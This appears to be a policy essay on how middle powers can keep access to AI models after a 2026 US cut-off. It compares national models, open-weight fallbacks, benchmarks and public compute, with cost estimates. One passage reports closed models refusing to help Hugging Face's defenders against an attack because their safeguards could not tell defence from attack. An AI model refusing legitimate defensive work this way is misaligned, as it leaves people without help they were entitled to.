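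The case also does not show how much damage a long cut-off would do. Fable 5 was three days old, so few organisations can have rebuilt their work around it. Customers who switched to Opus 4.8 lost only Fable 5's improvements over a slightly older model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities. This is plausible given how good Mythos 5 is at finding flaws, but nobody has published an estimate of the damage.

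### Bargaining power and chokepoints

The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that at the G7 summit in June, Emmanuel Macron told Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that an American power to switch models off would also hurt American AI companies. He was appealing to bargaining power, which is what a state can demand because refusal would hurt the other side more. French customers matter much less to the Commerce Department, which sent the letter, than they do to Anthropic.

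The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman trace such power in the world economy to the structure of international networks, many of which have a few hubs that nearly everyone has to use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. In 2012, for example, European sanctions forced the Belgian company SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, to disconnect many Iranian banks. A hub becomes a chokepoint when those who depend on it have no acceptable alternative.

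Closed frontier models fit this description fairly well, since a few American companies run them on servers they control. But a chokepoint weakens with use, as Christoph's example of Japan and South Korea showed, and American models show some signs of this. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, customers used the top American and Chinese developers' models about equally in May. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds, while use of the Chinese models tripled. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* lists unpredictable American access among the reasons. Chinese models were also much cheaper, and a strong new one came out that month, so the suspension probably explains only part of the shift.

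Middle powers also have chokepoints, such as the Dutch machines for printing circuits on chips. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that these help only a country that can endure the American response, which could extend beyond AI to trade or defence. A fallback makes it easier to hold out. Suppose a country loses €50 million a day without any advanced model, and a fallback preserves 70 per cent of that value. The loss drops to €15 million a day, so the country can hold out more than three times as long for the same total cost.

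### Why a benchmark can't keep a model available

A benchmark works only by influencing the developer's choices, and an export order overrides those choices. Thai hospitals would still have lost Fable 5 on 12 June even if it had scored 98 per cent on a Thai medical benchmark. An access condition also fails, because the developer can't break American law to meet a foreign health ministry's demands.

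A successful benchmark can make losing access to a foreign model more harmful. If the benchmark makes an American model much better at Thai case notes, more hospitals will use it and give up their older software. The ministry should still want the model to improve at Thai, but it should put some of what it gains into a fallback.

The ministry can use the test to choose that fallback by running the same questions on open-weight models every few months and keeping a copy of the best one. Open-weight developers may also start training for the test, which would improve the fallback along with the American model. The hospitals still need a downloaded copy, machines to run it on and staff who have practised switching to it.

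### A national fallback, a frontier laboratory or better contracts

*Against Comparative Advantage* argues for a national model as a permanent fallback, because a country that loses access to frontier models can't make do with older ones in fields where a small lead matters, such as cyber defence, or in markets where the best product wins most of the customers. Access to American models is uncertain even without an order cutting it off, because developers increasingly reserve their most capable models for approved users. A foreign government can also restrict access gradually, through smaller quotas or slower service.

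The essay then argues that open-weight models are not a safe substitute, since companies may stop publishing them and the best come from China. It proposes that state-backed laboratories work with industrial partners to improve on the best open-weight models. Specialist firms and the security services could build on the result, and American companies would face a better alternative when they set prices. But if companies do stop publishing open-weight models, the laboratories would lose the models they were supposed to improve on and have to do far more of the work themselves.

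Leicht thinks a country would gain little from a model that stays some distance behind the frontier. If the United States restricts access to its best systems, he argues, having a weaker model won't protect anyone, and followers will find it harder to copy models they can't see. If access stays open, a country is better off importing American models. Real sovereignty would then require a frontier laboratory, which he thinks would cost about $500 billion over four years.

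| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy rebates, payments to host regions and other political support | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Buying existing developers' teams and technology | $25 billion |
| Computing capacity until the new sites open | $25 billion |
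| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for programming | $3 billion |

The items total $486 billion to $511 billion. The European Union, Canada and Australia would start the project, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. A single company with highly paid founders would run it, and each government would appoint a senior politician to deal with the company. Leicht hopes the project will produce a first model, a few months behind the frontier, soon after the data centres open, and a frontier model about two years after the launch.

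At $125 billion a year, the project would cost the three founding members roughly half a per cent of their combined annual output. They could afford that, as they showed in the pandemic. Getting chips would be harder, because they would come from Nvidia and the US government could block the sale. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold the machines and materials that Nvidia's suppliers need, so that Nvidia lobbies for the project. He admits that this would use up the coalition's best bargaining power on one uncertain project.

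He also worries that the United States could tempt members away with investment or exemptions, and that voters might turn against AI before the model was ready. He invites sceptical readers to take the plan as proof that sovereignty is out of reach, and expects no government to try it. For now he prefers access deals and closer ties with American companies. His estimates are guesses, as he says, but they make smaller programmes that promise frontier independence look unrealistic.

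The June suspension fits neither of his two scenarios, since access disappeared for 19 days and then came back. A model somewhat behind the frontier could be useful during such a gap if it was better than whatever else was still available.

Christoph thinks a finance ministry should judge both plans as it would any other public spending, by asking which national aim each serves, how much bargaining power it creates and what else the money could buy. Japan's state-backed investment fund bought JSR, a maker of photoresists, in a $6 billion deal in 2024. Japan could already restrict JSR's exports by law, so in his view the purchase added little. He sees cheaper sources of bargaining power in the land, water and electricity that data centres need, provided the government doesn't give the advantage away in subsidies.

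He also wants contracts that let the buyer leave, with data it can move, engineers trained by the supplier, and small investments that end on a fixed date unless the government renews them. These terms help most against a supplier that raises its prices. They help less against an export order, because a hospital with contracts at both Anthropic and OpenAI still depends on the US government, which was restricting both companies' newest models at the end of June. At least one alternative therefore has to run on machines that American companies don't control.

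Some companies already use such a mixture. The American delivery company DoorDash sends its hardest tasks to Fable and simpler ones to the open-weight Kimi K2.6, according to Huang and Li in *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love*. It does this to save money, but software that can already direct work to two models is easier to switch over if one becomes unavailable.

### How far open-weight models trail

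Estimates from 2026 mostly put the best open-weight models two to eight months behind the best closed ones. In May, the American testing centre found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AISI put the gap in hacking skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched February's Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it did only about as well as an Anthropic model from the previous November.

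Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the gap at 4.4 months in September, using METR's measurements of the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but Epoch AI also estimated the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises the engineer Sebastian Raschka's comparison of models on one fixed index, with results up to 3 December. Most of the open-weight models were two to six months behind proprietary models when their weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in the comparison, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

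A country in an emergency may be further behind than these figures imply, because they mostly describe models running on large, well-equipped servers. In Mozilla's data, the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best for a single chip was 23 points below. A clinic with one server would be limited to these smaller models, though a central public machine could run a larger one for many users. The estimates also leave out models that developers keep for themselves or for approved partners, so the true gap may be wider.

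For many jobs, a fallback model can be a few months behind the best ones. When Hugging Face came under attack, closed models refused to help its defenders because the models' safeguards could not distinguish defence from attack. The company instead used a GLM model without those restrictions, according to ITmedia's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The fallback was useful because the better models were unavailable, even though no government had cut off access.

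### Whether new open-weight models will keep coming

Nearly all the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. According to RedMonk analysts cited by ITmedia, the few exceptions include Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, and Nvidia's Nemotron. A country that relies on open-weight models in case the US cuts off access to its models therefore depends partly on China.

In July, China's commerce ministry discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which makes GLM, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Huang and Li describe the options as stricter reviews before release, delayed publication and restrictions on some users, such as foreign organisations. Later that month, Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI in a public speech.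 In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that the speech also called for security and control, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance these with openness, though some observers took Xi's encouragement as a final decision.

China has since proposed new export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of models, though it isn't doing so now.

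Companies may also close their models for commercial reasons. RedMonk found that companies are waiting longer to release a model's weights after announcing it, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model. The United States could also interfere. In late July the White House hinted at banning American companies from using Chinese models, and 235 companies protested in a letter.

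None of this affects copies that people have already downloaded, as *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* explains. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, so a ministry could store it on an ordinary external hard drive. But if open-weight releases stopped when open models were four months behind the frontier, and frontier models kept improving, the stored copies would be 16 months behind a year later.

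Access to chips is a separate weakness. In November 2026 the United States introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that offer large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold for a large amount is about 750 chips like those in Isambard-AI, based on figures in The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A ministry that plans to rent emergency capacity from a commercial data centre should check who the data centre's other customers are. Owning enough chips before an emergency would avoid the problem.

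### What a national fallback is worth

The yearly value of a national model as a fallback is roughly

value = p × L × D × s

where p is the yearly chance of a cut-off, L is its length in days and D is the daily value of access to frontier models. The last term, s, is the extra share of that value that a national model preserves beyond the best open-weight model. Without s, the formula would credit the national model with benefits that the country could get from a free download.

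Suppose the chance is 20 per cent, the cut-off lasts 20 days and access is worth €50 million a day. An open-weight model preserves 70 per cent of the value and a national model 75 per cent, a difference of five points. All these numbers are invented. The result is

0.20 × 20 × €50 million × 0.05 = €10 million a year

If the cut-off lasted 365 days, the result would be about €183 million. The second row below assumes that open-weight releases stopped long ago, so a well-maintained national model preserves 30 points more than an ageing downloaded model.

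| Advantage over the best open-weight model | 20-day cut-off | 365-day cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | €10 million a year | €183 million a year |
| 30 points | €60 million a year | €1.1 billion a year |

The figures in the right-hand column are probably too high, because they keep the chance at 20 per cent even though a year-long cut-off is surely much less likely than a short one for an American ally. With a 1 per cent chance and a five-point advantage, the figure for a year-long cut-off is about €9 million a year, slightly less than for the short one.

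Five points is also a generous estimate for most existing national models. Apertus was well behind other open-weight models when it came out, so a ministry would have chosen one of those for most tasks and s would have been zero. It would also have been zero for many customers in June, when Opus 4.8 was still on sale. A national model adds value in the formula where it is clearly better than the alternatives, perhaps in Romansh, or where an army can't trust a Chinese model at all. For the army, the proper comparison is with the best model it would accept, and the advantage could be much larger than five points.

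The daily value of a fallback is hard to estimate as well. Staff can postpone some work for a few days, so a short cut-off may do less harm per day than a long one. In cyber defence, though, the first day may be the worst, because attackers won't postpone their attacks.

The formula also assumes that everyone switches at once. If hospitals and tax offices need ten days to move to the fallback, a 20-day cut-off leaves only ten days in which it is any use, and the national model's extra value falls to €5 million a year. The delay wastes far more of the open-weight model's value:

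0.20 × 10 × €50 million × 0.70 = €70 million a year

With these invented numbers, if a country already had an open-weight model and the machines to run it, practising the switch until it took no time would help seven times as much as adding a national model that was five points better.

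## Costs and influence compared

The proposal for a French medical test comes from an April 2026 essay. Its author wants middle powers to stop funding national champions and instead pay for benchmarks in fields such as medicine, law and their own languages, then make good scores a condition of sale. The author estimates that this would cost about 1 per cent as much as a national champion and work about 100 times better. An initial $100 million over five years would pay for an institute with authority over procurement, which would publish three major tests within 36 months.

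Taken literally, a hundredth of the cost and a hundred times the effect mean 10,000 times as much influence per dollar. The author may have meant only 100 times as much, which the lower cost alone would give if the effects were equal.

### Which figures survive a check

Some of the essay's figures match official documents, including the headline budget of India's AI programme and the Hausa scores in OpenAI's system card. Others are the author's own estimates but look reasonable. For example, the author estimates that Humanity's Last Exam cost under $2 million, and the earlier rough calculation gave $0.9 million, excluding the organisers' salaries. But the author also claims, without a source, that this test redirected hundreds of millions of dollars of research.

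The 1 per cent figure holds only if one French test, at $10 million excluding maintenance, is compared with a billion-dollar national champion. The full $100 million programme would be 1.6 per cent of Japan's planned state aid for a national model, about a quarter of the reported budget of South Korea's model contest, and five times the cost of Apertus.

The essay also claims that developers spend 1,000 to 10,000 times as much on beating a benchmark as it cost to make. For a $5 million test, that would be $5 billion to $50 billion. Anthropic spent a total of $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). The essay's estimate seems to include the cost of a whole training run, although a developer can improve a model's Thai by changing a small part of the run.

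Even the essay's figure for the cost of a training run is unreliable. It says that a forthcoming OpenAI model took 100,000 to 500,000 H100-days of pre-training, and that runs on this scale cost $5–15 billion. But at $2 per H100-hour, 500,000 H100-days would cost $24 million. The number of H100-days is probably too low, since Epoch AI's estimate for the older Grok 4 works out at about 10 million.

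The $100 million budget is more plausible. At the midpoint of the French estimates, a test costs $15 million to build and $12.5 million to maintain for five years. Three such tests would cost $82.5 million and leave $3.5 million a year for the rest of the institute. The budget is enough to write good tests, but it doesn't guarantee that any developer will use them.

The claim that benchmarks work 100 times better than national models is given without a derivation, and no single multiplier can cover both influencing frontier models and keeping access during a cut-off. For influence, the comparison means dividing by a number close to zero, because there is no documented case of a middle power's national model changing what OpenAI or Google does. Benchmarks, in turn, have almost no effect on access during a cut-off.

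### Developer spending per public dollar

A narrower version of the claim is easier to test. For each dollar a government spends on a benchmark, how much developer spending does it move? The expected amount is

influence ratio = R × u × k / C

where R is the developer spending that a successful benchmark redirects, u is the chance of uptake, k is the share of the redirected spending that would not have happened anyway, and C is the public cost. IFP budgets $5 million for a test. If k is 30 per cent, a pessimistic and an optimistic case give

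(50 million × 0.10 × 0.30) / 5 million = 0.3

(500 million × 0.50 × 0.30) / 5 million = 15

In the first case, the government spends more than $3 to redirect $1 of developer spending. In the second, it redirects $15 for each dollar it spends. To break even, a successful test would have to redirect $167 million at 10 per cent uptake, but only $33 million at 50 per cent. A government can influence uptake more than the other numbers, for example through an access condition.

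Nobody has measured k for a government benchmark, but it is probably lowest for popular subjects. OpenAI already wanted its models to be better at mathematics when it funded FrontierMath, which the essay treats as the clearest evidence that benchmarks are valuable. A state that paid for a similar test would mostly subsidise work that would have happened anyway.

### What developers spend on practice tasks

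Spending on training environments gives some idea of R. A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which a model practises tasks and a program usually scores the results. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The news site ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030.

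Suppliers' revenues suggest a market of similar size. Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade training material, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 per cent came from companies that build general-purpose models. Its rival Handshake was earning nearly $1 billion a year from such work, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. These revenues overlap with the developers' budgets, so we can't add the two. They also leave out the environments developers build themselves.

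Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 a task, and said that contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Training on a task also uses about $2,400 of compute, according to an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds environments. Suppose a developer wants to do well on a Thai medical test and signs a contract worth $1 million a quarter. At $1,000 each, it gets 4,000 tasks in a year. Including compute, the year costs

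4,000 × ($1,000 + $2,400) = $13.6 million

Four developers doing the same would spend about $54 million, close to the pessimistic case. Reaching $500 million would take nine years at that rate, or contracts nine times as large. Spending could reach that level for a test of office work that customers everywhere need, but this is much less likely for a test of Thai medicine.

Developers could easily afford to spend more. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, and according to The Decoder the company planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026. An extra $500 million would be less than 2 per cent of that planned training budget. But the same money could improve a model's programming or office skills, which bring in customers from every country.

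### Redirected spending and public benefit

A developer's spending on Thai medicine is a cost, and it benefits patients only if the model gets better at something their doctors need. A developer might spend $50 million training its model to match the style of the test questions without improving patient care. Or it might fix most of the model's errors for almost nothing by adding one good Thai textbook to the training data. The first case would count as a success under the influence ratio and the second as a failure.

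To estimate the benefit, a ministry could start with the work itself. Suppose a better model saves 20,000 doctors five minutes a day on 220 working days a year, and an hour of a doctor's time is worth $20. The time saved is worth about $7.3 million a year. With a 50 per cent chance of uptake, and 30 per cent of the improvement due to the test, the expected benefit is

$7.3 million × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ $1.1 million a year

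A $5 million test would take about four and a half years to pay for itself. Preventing even a few serious mistakes could shorten that considerably, but the test would never pay for itself if doctors didn't trust the model. The payback time is the same whether developers spent $50 million or $500 million on the improvement.

Redirecting a company's money also takes it away from other work. If a company moves its language specialists from Vietnamese to Thai, Thailand gains at Vietnam's expense. If it takes staff from safety research, Thailand may lose too. And the developer keeps the revenue from the better product, so the ministry may pay more for an improvement it helped bring about.

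### The instruments side by side

The costs below come from the programmes and estimates described earlier. They cover different periods, so they show the scale of each commitment but not exactly what the same amount of influence would cost under each one.

| Instrument | Typical public cost | Time to effect | Aims it serves | Main way it fails | Which states can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
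| Benchmark alone | $1.5–10 million per test | Six months to several years | Influence over abilities; some knowledge of models | Developers ignore it or train narrowly for it | Any, though a large market helps |
| Benchmark with an access condition | $10–20 million to build, $2–3 million a year to maintain, plus enforcement | Probably two to four years, including notice to companies | Influence over abilities; some knowledge; jurisdiction over products on sale | Developers leave, or sellers avoid the rule | Large markets, or small ones that agree on one test |
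| State testing | $10–80 million a year | Days for a safeguard repair, once testers have access | Knowledge of models; influence over safeguards | The developer or its government withholds the model | Any for open-weight models; trusted partners for closed ones |
| Public compute | About $400 million over its life for a machine like Isambard-AI | Two to five years | Jurisdiction; continued access, if a good model is ready to run | The machine ages, or has no suitable model or staff | States with money, power and permission to import chips |
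| National model | Single-digit millions to adapt a model; $20 million to several billion to train one | Months to adapt; one to three years to train | Jurisdiction; continued access; better service in a neglected language | It falls behind and few people use it | Almost any for adaptation; rich states or groups for large models |

Benchmarks are the cheapest way to influence what models are good at, even if developers ignore most of them. They do little for access or jurisdiction, so a health minister worried about being cut off again can't just move the whole compute budget into benchmarks.

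Conditions on market access may be becoming less effective because developers have more customers than they can serve. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that demand for Anthropic's services has consistently exceeded its compute. A company in that position can leave a small market and sell the same computing time elsewhere. The threat of losing access to a market will influence developers more if capacity catches up with demand.

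Saturation is easier to delay in some subjects than in others. Epoch AI suggests using problems in which a model can keep finding better solutions even after it outperforms people. For example, a ministry could score models on how quickly their plans get ambulances to patients in a simulated city. This wouldn't work for drug interactions, where the right answer is usually fixed.

### How the instruments depend on each other

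Running tests requires computing power. Kimi K3 needs at least 64 chips, so Isambard-AI's allowance of 10,000 chip-hours for new users would run one copy for about six and a half days. A ministry could use that time to test the model on a secret medical exam, but testing closed models would still require an agreement with the developer.

A test question that every model fails can show how far models have to go, but reinforcement learning needs tasks on which the model succeeds at least occasionally, so that there is a success to reward. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2–3 per cent of the time, and one suggested dropping tasks once the success rate reaches about 70 per cent. A government could therefore publish easier practice tasks along with its test. Producing 4,000 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $4 million, and every developer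 could use them. Developers would still have to pay for the compute, but they would no longer have to find Thai doctors and check their work.

Governments would compete with AI developers for the same experts. ForkLog reports that about 20 per cent of the contractors at Labelbox, one of OpenAI's suppliers, earn more than $90 an hour, and that rates for the best experts may reach $150–250. A ministry can still recruit doctors who want better tools for their own hospitals, but it shouldn't assume they will work for low rates.

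People who have trained models can help to write tests because they know how a model can score well on a test without doing what it is meant to measure. But Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that task writers needed subject knowledge and prompting skill more than machine-learning expertise. A national model is therefore an expensive way to train test writers. If a country already has one, its engineers could help doctors to find loopholes, as long as they don't control a test that compares their own model with others.

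Benchmarks can also help decide who gets public computing time. Britain's recent call offered 8 million chip-hours. Suppose it set aside 800,000 of them for work on medical records. It could give 16 teams 10,000 hours each, test their models on secret questions, and give the best four teams another 160,000 hours each. Testing the winners' models on new questions at the end would show whether they had merely learned the first test. The other 90 per cent of the hours should stay open to work that no benchmark measures, such as the study of malicious training documents.

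### A small language community

Iceland or the Romansh-speaking part of Switzerland can't threaten OpenAI with the loss of a large market, but communities like these can offer text and recordings that developers would struggle to collect. Christoph points to Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that built a speech dataset and licensed it on terms that keep the benefits with the community. He thinks data keeps its value if it is current, legal to use and hard for others to assemble.

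With $10 million over five years, a community might spend $5 million on recordings, text and practice tasks, $1.5 million on a modest test, and $3.5 million on adapting an open-weight model and running it for schools and local offices. It could borrow time on a larger neighbour's supercomputer to train the model. Offering the data to every developer would probably improve more products than licensing it to one, but the community would give up some control over how the data is used. It could release ordinary text freely and keep personal or sacred recordings under licence.

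### A large regulated market

India and the European Union each have enough customers to make an access condition worth trying. Either could start by asking for benchmark scores in hospital tenders and approving at least two suppliers. It could then add a pass mark in fields where the benchmark is shown to predict good work. In the European Union, medical device law would mean doing most of this through procurement and reimbursement.

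The essay's $100 million could pay for some access as well as influence if the government built one major test instead of three. The test would cost $27.5 million over five years, and a testing team the size of the American centre would cost $50 million. The remaining $22.5 million could buy chips for about ten copies of Kimi K3, at Isambard-AI's price of £25,000 a chip. Ten copies would serve only the most urgent users, and the government would still have to pay for electricity, buildings and practice in switching over.

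### A chip-supplying state

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan already have something American developers need, and keeping it costs much less than building a frontier model. Christoph notes that Japan's export controls on photoresists cost no public money. In May 2026, according to a Reuters report he cites, the state-backed fund that bought the manufacturer JSR was already considering selling it, but the interested buyers were Japanese, so the controls would still apply.

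Using such power openly encourages customers to find other suppliers and invites retaliation. Leicht doubts that Japan or South Korea would reliably join a frontier project that Washington opposed, partly because both need American security guarantees. A chip-supplying state could instead ask for terms that the United States can grant without much loss, such as notice before a model is cut off, early access for the state's testers and permission to keep using models in hospitals during a dispute. It would still need an open-weight model to fall back on in case those promises fail. It could also pay for a test in its own language, although relying on Dutch chipmaking machines, for example, gives a company no particular reason to improve its models' Dutch.
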